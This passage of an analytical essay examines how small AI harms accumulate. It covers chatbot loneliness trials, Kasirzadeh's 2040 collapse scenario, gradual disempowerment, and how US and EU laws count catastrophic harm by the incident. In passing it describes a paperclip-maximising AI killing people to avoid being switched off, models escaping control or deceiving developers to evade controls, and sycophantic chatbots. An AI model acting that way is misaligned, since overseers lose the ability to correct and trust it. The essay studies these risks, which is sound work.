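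OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for both users and messages in a typical week in October 2025. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
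| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The last row comes from this calculation:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people

Only 0.03% of messages showed such attachment, a fifth of the share of users who showed it. Counting messages instead of users makes the problem look smaller, much as counting harmful steps hid harmed episodes in the G-CARB tests.

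These figures don't measure how much distress ChatGPT causes. People in crisis may turn to a chatbot because it is available, and OpenAI gives no comparison with people who don't use one. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change significantly and that its methods flag some harmless conversations to catch more of the serious ones. It adds that the categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

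### Trials that last for weeks

To separate cause from coincidence, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly chose half of a large sample of French adults and asked them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the other group, showed more signs of depression and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, adds that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group enjoyed their conversations. Asking participants to rate each conversation would therefore not have revealed the harm.

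Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot helped about as much as talking to another person, and that the improvement recurred when people had a conversation every day for a week. These results can be consistent with the French trial, because a conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening but also replace a dinner with friends, and a short study is more likely to detect the relief.

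A third possibility is that chatbot conversations have no effect. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, but those who used a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

To show accumulation, a study has to measure the same people repeatedly and find that the effect grows. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one.

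At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the advantage had fallen to 4 points. People also became sadder each week about conversations ending, and the increase was slightly steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health. This is some of the best evidence of change over repeated use, although most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model.

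In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot over three weeks, or used no chatbot. The sycophantic group rated its satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or how willing they were to accept that they might be wrong.

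Only some of these effects accumulated. People felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But their greater willingness to seek advice from it appeared early and then persisted, so the first few conversations may have caused most of the increase. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that small effects could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. Such effects would accumulate across people, even if no individual got steadily worse.

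The trial also shows why testing single conversations may fail. The difference in satisfaction was about 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a simple trial needs roughly 16/d² people in each group. If the effect built up evenly over the 12 conversations, the numbers would be:

All 12 conversations: 16 ÷ 0.2² = 400 people per group

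One conversation: 16 ÷ (0.2 ÷ 12)² = 57,600 people per group

A trial of ordinary size could therefore detect the total but would almost certainly miss the contribution of any one conversation.

### Following people for a year

Few trials last longer than a month, so evidence about longer use comes mainly from surveys. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users tended to remain so, and those who remained more engaged with chatbots at the second survey had slightly lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between engagement and lower well-being.

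The estimated effect is small. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation heavier at the start had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through their continued use. It is also unclear what caused what, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time. Someone who lost touch with friends might have become unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. Hedrih (2026) reports on another year-long study, in four English-speaking countries, which suggests that lonely people seek company from chatbots and that this may make them lonelier.

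Randomized trials don't always identify the cause either. Li and colleagues cite a four-week trial in which the type of chatbot and conversation people were assigned made no significant difference to their well-being. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but their extra use may have been a symptom of low well-being rather than a cause.

Developers could test for harmful patterns without waiting a year. Li and colleagues suggest running a model through simulated sessions while varying the order in which the user reveals information, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. An evaluator could then check whether the model's replies express more certainty about something without new evidence for it. OpenAI says it is developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Such tests can show how a model behaves over time, but a simulated user can't become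 lonely, so researchers still need to study people to support claims about harm.

Monitoring real users across sessions would provide better evidence, but it would also intrude on their privacy. To notice that someone has been asking for the same reassurance for six months, a company has to keep six months of that person's private conversations. Li and colleagues therefore recommend asking for consent and limiting how much a monitor stores and for how long, even though a shorter record makes slow changes harder to detect.

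## Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating social harms, and gradual disempowerment

The effects researchers have measured in chatbot users are small compared with an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can never recover. Toby Ord's definition excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". He sees an existential catastrophe as "the point where we failed", the decisive moment of human history.

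Kasirzadeh, whose paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, thinks this view leaves out one of the ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. She contrasts two hypotheses:

- On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent AI system.
- On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

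The standard example of a decisive catastrophe is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or to make paperclips from their bodies.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative catastrophe with climate change, where each emission seems minor, and the build-up of nuclear weapons, where each addition raises the danger slightly. Climate change is the closer match to the draws of water because the emissions themselves do the damage, while a nuclear stockpile accumulates risk but does its damage only if somebody starts a war.

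Ord could accept all this and still ask when recovery became impossible. Even a decline that lasts decades may have such a moment, but identifying it in time could be as hard as identifying which groundwater withdrawal lets seawater into the coastal aquifer.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. The letters stand for social problems that AI has made worse:

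| Letters | Problem | The world in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| M | Manipulation | Personalised propaganda and convincing fakes make reasoned public debate almost impossible |
| I | Insecurity | Criminals use hacked household devices to attack infrastructure, small laboratories engineer deadly pathogens, and people can't tell real documents from fake ones |
| S, T | Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies as well as authoritarian states watch their citizens, who censor themselves |
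| E | Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth |
| R | Rights infringement | AI systems invade people's privacy and single some of them out unfairly |

Each problem makes others harder to solve. People who have fallen for one false story are easier to mislead with the next. When governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. A universal basic income might have helped those who lost their jobs, but companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. AI trading programs can set off chains of failures that go beyond events like the Flash Crash.

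Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services and bring down financial markets that were already unstable. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Small errors in AI systems become serious ones in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

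The attack does so much damage partly because society has lost its ability to absorb shocks. To see how much this can matter, suppose that a healthy society has a 1% chance each year of meeting a shock it can't survive, and a weakened one has a 10% chance. Over twenty years, the chance of collapse is:

Healthy society: 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Weakened society: 1 − 0.90^20 ≈ 88%

The shocks themselves can be identical in the two cases. The weakened society simply can't survive as many of them.

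Kasirzadeh compares the two routes to catastrophe in three respects:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of disturbance | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruptions |
| Spread | Rapidly, through every important part of society | Along particular routes between groups of connected institutions |
| Development | Accelerates in one direction with nothing to hold it back | Disruptions interact and gradually reduce society's ability to correct itself |

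The paperclip system, for example, acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more and harder for people to stop. In the accumulative case, no system needs to be that capable, because the disruptions reinforce one another.

### Past collapses and unpredictable systems

One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and gives the example of Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

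This is a good argument that a collapse could spread around the world, but not that it would be permanent. Economies recovered from the pandemic, and the connections that spread the disruption also carried vaccines. To show that a collapse would be irreversible, Kasirzadeh would need to explain what would prevent the survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries. Her scenario ends with wars and global dysfunction, and she describes irreversible collapse as possible at that point. The objection applies less to what she calls the weaker interpretation of her hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential.

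The other objection is that nobody can track or predict how so many small disruptions will combine, so the hypothesis is of little use. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage, because a model of the connections between different parts of society can guide monitoring. She proposes bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons.

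In her reply, Kasirzadeh explains why monitoring would be valuable, but not whether it can work. Monitoring requires knowing which quantities to watch and what levels are dangerous. She leaves the choice of thresholds to later work and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis. She also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which may be right but isn't evidence that either is likely.

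### A decisive trigger and malicious acts

The scenario has two further difficulties as an example of accumulation. The first is that, by the usual test of causation, the single decision to launch the cyberattack caused the catastrophe, because the collapse wouldn't have happened when it did without the attack. Kasirzadeh says a modest disturbance could be enough in a fragile society, but this attack blacks out three continents.

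Whether the collapse is accumulative depends on what would have happened without the attack. If a severe storm or a bank failure would soon have had the same effect, stopping the attack would only have delayed the collapse. In the twenty-year example, a safeguard that prevented half of the fatal shocks would lower the weakened society's chance of collapse from 88% to 64%, still far above the 18% that the healthy society faces without any safeguard.

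Second, several parts of the scenario aren't benign. A safeguard that checks one request at a time could refuse to help engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid, and many already try to. Kasirzadeh says no single AI application in the scenario poses an immediate existential threat, but a pathogen that killed a million people would also fall short of that threshold, and it would be catastrophic by almost any other standard. The layoffs and the purchases of household devices are more like the draws of water, because a reviewer would have little reason to block any of them.

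### Replacing people one at a time

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that requires no malicious act or triggering event. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and judgment. If AI systems gradually take over that work, institutions may stop serving human interests, and people may no longer be able to change them.

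Each step can make sense for whoever takes it. An employer replaces an accountant with a cheaper AI system, a reader chooses an AI-written story because it is more entertaining, and a minister has an AI system draft a law because it is faster. Anyone who refuses may fall behind those who don't. The effects build up in three areas:

- In the economy, people lose their wages and then their part in deciding what gets produced.
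- In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their psychological weaknesses. Until now, a culture that made its members unable to work tended to die out. This check disappears once AI systems do the work.
- In politics, a state that no longer needs its citizens as workers has less reason to listen to them. It could also use AI to suppress a revolt. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial precedent.

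Losses in one area make it harder to recover in the others. People without wages have less influence over politicians, who then have less reason to share the wealth that AI creates. In a culture where people approve of handing decisions to AI, they accept the loss of wages and influence more easily.

These decisions can pass even the test of repair, because almost every one can be reversed when it is made, even though the whole series may not be reversible. If a ministry with 1,000 officials replaces one of them with AI each week, the tenth replacement is easy to reverse, because 990 people still know the work and can train a new colleague. By the 990th, only ten are left, and once they have gone there may be nobody to teach a successor.

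The loss of human influence is existential only if it is permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. The paper rates human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low score describes people's influence when it is measured and doesn't establish that the loss is permanent. Choosing what to measure also involves value judgments, such as whose influence counts and which decisions people should still be able to contest.

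*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk without "a single defining event". In its version of the pathway, capable AI comes into wide use, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. The paper therefore treats managing this risk as largely a matter of how society adopts AI and meets people's needs, rather than of the AI systems themselves. A filter on an agent's tool calls can't address this, because an AI that replaces an accountant may do nothing except keep accurate accounts.

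Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between gradual disempowerment and the disempowerment they measured in chatbot conversations. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If people on these teams defer too much to their assistants, the teams' work may no longer reflect human values but could still win because it is cheaper or better. The conversations show that some users defer this way, but provide no evidence about competition between teams.

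### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power, rather than with nobody holding it.

In the economy, people would stop earning wages but would still own companies and other capital, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned income of their own, governments could tax it. For example, if they earned 90% of all income and paid half of it in tax, people would still receive 55% of the total:

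10% + (0.5 × 90%) = 55%

Those people would also be the customers for AI-made culture. Others would see who was flourishing and who was addicted to a product, and would copy those who were flourishing. As for the state, Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control. With truthful AI advisers, they would know what was coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

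Defenders of the scenario reply that formal ownership and office may not bring real control. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. An AI system that faithfully serves a ministry may advance the ministry's own interests instead of those of the minister or the public. Property and tax income also depend on the state's continued protection. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have no other income if she loses them. And customers' demand does little to constrain culture if culture shapes what they want.

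The example of kings can also be used against the idea of gradual disempowerment. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later kings gave up most of their power peacefully. This looks more like a series of takeovers, followed by concessions to avoid another, than a gradual process that nobody noticed.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as aligned AI. In a modest sense, a system is aligned if it does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. Davidson thinks this kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument think it isn't enough, because developers and institutions may want things that are bad for most people. Davidson also points out that handing decisions to a well-aligned system could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

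Whether a small elite keeps its power matters little for judging decisions one at a time. Davidson finds it much more convincing that economic, cultural and political pressures could disempower most people without anyone deliberately seizing power. Billions of people would then lose their influence through decisions that a reviewer had no particular reason to block.

His other main argument is that a slow process gives people time to understand and correct it. That works only if they can recognise the problem. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the original argument assumes institutions now work well enough for people to correct their mistakes. A society that has already become worse at reasoning together might not notice it was losing control, or might not agree on a response.

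Estimates of likelihood differ widely. Davidson guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if AI systems are aligned with their users and developers. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. Both estimates are personal judgments, not based on a model or data that others could check.

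### People who fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. The feedback loops in both accounts only make things worse. In his view, both leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the process, because they treat people as onlookers who adapt to whatever technology brings.

Workers have resisted labour-saving technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance as AI spreads, because many of the workers who stand to lose their jobs are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's labour protections may soften the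 shock, while the Chinese government can control how companies use AI and what the public hears about it.

He proposes the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI change society enough to redirect the technology. This could happen before such AI exists. People who believe a forecast of disempowerment could then organise to prevent it from coming true.

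The criticism is strongest against any claim that gradual decline is inevitable. Decline depends on whether damage builds up faster than society recovers, and a scenario that leaves out recovery can't show which is faster. Kasirzadeh does include some recovery. Her diagram of accumulating risk shows temporary recoveries, and citizens in her account resist surveillance, although their resistance leads governments to increase it.

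The historical cases also show only that people resist, which doesn't mean they succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machinery, and they lived when employers still needed workers and governments needed soldiers. Jedlička accepts that suppressing a revolt can entrench the existing order, and that past luck doesn't guarantee humanity will survive alongside AI smarter than people. He also thinks disempowerment could proceed quietly for years before unrest suddenly interrupts it.

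### Expert ratings of separate risks

The best evidence on what specialists expect comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, looking five years ahead. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading one another's reasons.

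They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance and competition between developers or states 16.6%.

Several risk categories overlap with Kasirzadeh's scenario. Weapons and cyberattacks, false information, and concentration of power were among the five risks with the highest expected severity. Even if people took practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment, as well as for dangerous capabilities and environmental harm.

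These figures show that many specialists take social harms seriously, but provide little evidence about existential catastrophe. A severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. By comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. They also describe their own percentages as averages of expert belief, which may not match real-world frequencies.

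Ratings of separate risks can't reveal how the risks combine. If 18 of them each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If they overlapped heavily, it could be much lower, though not below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Neither calculation covers a catastrophe caused by several harms that each fall short of the threshold. A five-year horizon is also short for a process that may take decades.

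### Survival models and the precautionary principle

Some models of AI risk leave out accumulating harms. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise one such model, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, humanity survives if any one of four things happens: technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy it, society bans such AI, the AI's goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people can keep the AI safe despite its goals.

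Destruction therefore requires all four protections to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Vredenburgh objects that technical limits don't remove accumulative risk, because widespread use of weaker systems can still make society fragile. Suppose this fragility leads to destruction in 20% of the cases where technical limits hold. Those are half of all cases, so they add 10 percentage points and bring the overall chance to 16.25%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how most of the danger could lie in cases that count as safe in the model.

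She also doubts that an accident would provide a warning in time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks spent decades reducing their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed robust until reserves were too low. Regulators now use stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks researchers should develop similar tests for AI's effects on society, to measure fragility before a failure occurs.

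Another possible protection is the precautionary principle, which is roughly that decision-makers should avoid any policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that what the principle permits depends on how many choices decision-makers consider together. It permits introducing one more AI system, which adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, but it may forbid introducing all the systems together because of their combined risk. Knowing that the danger level is near may not help if the boundary is vague, as in Nefsky's fishing village.

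The same problem can arise when small risks add up to a decisive catastrophe, for example as developers build a series of slightly more capable systems. The precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge one system or the whole series, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will judge the whole series, given how they have handled climate change.

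## Laws and company policies that count harm by the incident

Lawmakers regulating AI also have to choose whether to judge one event, one system or a whole series. The laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois cover a catastrophe only if the harm arises from a "single incident".

### The same definition in three states

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework doesn't have to cover anything outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

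The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a certain kind of harm. The harm has to meet three conditions:

- It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
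- It arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same three conditions. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three definitions as "virtually identical". The laws differ more in what happens after an incident:

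| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First yearly official report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | From 2028 |
| Yearly official advice on updating the law | Only on which models and developers it covers | On any part | On any part |

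None of the three laws covers the thousand irrigation controllers, for two separate reasons. No single incident emptied the aquifer, and pumping too much water is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. The flood was plainly a decisive catastrophe, since one command drowned the town, but the laws might not cover it either unless the controller had escaped its user's control. A controller that opened the floodgates by mistake did nothing that would normally count as murder or assault if a human did it, because those crimes generally require intent.

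The laws do cover risk that accumulates, as long as the harm arrives all at once. Suppose 100,000 agents run on one model, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of launching a billion-dollar cyberattack. The chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 10%

The definition refers to the risk from using or deploying the model, so a developer should assess the 10% and can't dismiss each agent's risk as negligible.

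The problem of counting arises again because the law doesn't treat a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that people could find elsewhere in "substantially similar form". Suppose a model assembles a hundred public facts into a workable plan for a weapon. A court would exclude all the facts if it compared each one with public sources, but it might exclude nothing if it compared the whole plan.

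### A thousand thefts of $2 million

Suppose AI agents running on one frontier model commit 1,000 separate thefts without human oversight, and each costs the victim $2 million:

1,000 × $2 million = $2 billion

The total is twice the threshold, but each theft is only 0.2% of it. If each theft counts as a separate incident, the losses are not a catastrophe under any of the three laws, and a developer that foresees them has not foreseen a catastrophic risk.

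How these laws apply therefore depends largely on what counts as an incident, which none of them defines. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two software failures that most people would call single incidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $115 per order.

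Each failure seems like one incident because a single update caused everything that followed. By the same reasoning, the thousand thefts could be one incident if they all resulted from one faulty release of the model. They look more like a thousand incidents if unrelated users each deployed an agent and each agent went wrong in a different way.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the July 2025 version of the bill counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under that wording, 1,000 thefts in one criminal scheme could have passed the threshold, but 1,000 unrelated thefts could not. The final law leaves out schemes and courses of conduct, which gives less room for adding harms together. It also lowers the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, so it covers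 smaller disasters.

In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that legislators had made to address opponents' concerns, including narrower definitions. One change affects which *critical safety incidents* developers have to report to the state. In the July version of the bill, these included any loss of control over a model that cost someone money or damaged their property. If the thefts had resulted from loss of control, the developer would have had to report all 1,000, and officials could have added them up. The final law counts loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But if a model simply steals $2 million and injures nobody, the developer usually doesn't have to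 report it.

The final bill also does not count falls in share prices as property damage, so a crash like the one in May 2010 would probably not qualify, however much investors lost.

Legislators had read about slower harms in the committee's September analysis, which describes *systemic* risks from widespread reliance on AI. These include disruption of the labour market and dependence on a few models whose faults could spread through healthcare and finance. The definition covers these risks only if they produce a single incident that is large enough and of a listed kind.

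### Systemic risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without requiring that the harm come from a single incident or reach a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products and services built on those models. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

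The thousand thefts could fit this definition if a shared weakness in the model made them possible, and nobody would need to show that they formed one incident. But "significant" is vague. Two billion dollars is about 0.01% of the EU's yearly output, so a developer could argue that the thefts had little effect on the market.

The Act's other definition, of a *serious incident*, does apply event by event, and its threshold is much lower than those in the American laws. An event qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. A $2 million theft could well count as serious harm to property, in which case the developer of a model with systemic risk would have to report each theft it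 learned about.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. It lists "compounding or cascading" effects among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk, meaning that the risk can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040. A thousand unrelated thefts add up but do not compound in this sense, although they may still count because of the model's reach.

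Developers who sign the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, but which ones they identify depends on their own judgment, so one developer could reasonably include users' growing reliance on its chatbot while another might leave it out.

Under the Code, the developer should also describe each serious incident and report related patterns in its monitoring data, such as a series of near misses. Regulators can then consider these events together before the harm becomes large.

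| Rule | Can 1,000 separate thefts count together? | Must the developer report one theft that hurts nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| California draft, July 2025 | Only within one scheme or course of conduct | Yes, if it resulted from loss of control |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Probably not | Usually not |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if their combined impact is significant | Yes, if the harm to property is serious |

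### How companies define severe harm

AI companies wrote their own definitions before any of these laws passed. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that was "directly caused by an AI model" and wouldn't have occurred without it.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that several models could each stay below the danger threshold but exceed it together. She wrote that attackers could combine models that are safe separately, or that automation could spread through so many areas of life that its effects accumulated into a catastrophe. She also objected to the word "directly", because AI might contribute to a catastrophe through a long chain of causes, such as an arms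 race that makes war more likely.

Her other complaint was that nobody had justified the numbers. A company that wants to avoid strict rules has a reason to argue for a higher threshold. The numbers vary widely. Just over 500 thefts of $2 million each would pass California's billion-dollar threshold, if they count together, but it would take 100,000 to cause $200 billion in damage.

Later policies addressed some of these concerns. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports that assess the danger from its models as a group, but these don't cover the combined effect of models from different companies. The state laws also replace direct causation with material contribution, so they cover some of the indirect causes that worried Kasirzadeh.

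OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. However, one of OpenAI's several criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, so a slow harm can qualify only if nobody can repair it. But each step may be repairable even though the whole series isn't, as when a ministry replaces its officials one at a time.

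Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of very capable AI covers "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and excludes any harm that happens regularly. It is reasonable to treat regular harms differently, because people can observe them, learn from them and correct the system, much as developers retrain a system in Christiano's low-stakes setting. But the exclusion works badly for harms that accumulate. A small theft repeated a thousand times is left out, because each theft is too small to be severe and the repetition makes it regular. Observation also doesn't help if the damage stays invisible until it is permanent, as damage to an aquifer can.

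In September 2025, DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a danger level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour over many interactions in high-stakes settings. An evaluator who applies this test has to consider more than one reply.

In 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that the framework still did not cover harm from honest mistakes or from the interaction of many agents, though DeepMind's own research discusses both. The paper also describes how a company could come to rely too heavily on AI and let its safety checks decay, which a later model could then exploit. Although this process is gradual, the paper's definition of severe harm requires a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

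### What environmental reviewers do differently

A 1978 American rule on cumulative environmental effects took the opposite approach. It required federal agencies reviewing a project under the National Environmental Policy Act to add the project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out.

To see how such a review works, suppose a farmer applies to dig the thousandth well into the shared aquifer. The reviewer needs three things:

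1. A baseline, which is the condition to compare against. Here, the aquifer can lose another 1,000,000 units before the wells run dry.
2. A boundary in space and time. The reviewer has to consider the whole aquifer over many years, since the effect on one field in one season would be negligible.
3. A list of other actions that affect the same resource. The other 999 wells take 9,990 units a day, and rain restores 9,000.

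The new well would take 10 units a day. Without it, the wells run dry in about 1,010 days, and with it they run dry in 1,000:

1,000,000 ÷ (9,990 − 9,000) ≈ 1,010 days

1,000,000 ÷ (10,000 − 9,000) = 1,000 days

A reviewer who considered only the new well would find almost nothing wrong with it. The cumulative review shows that the farms are in serious trouble, but also that refusing this one application would gain them only ten days. The Act requires officials to consider a project's effects before they approve it, but they may still approve it whatever those effects are.

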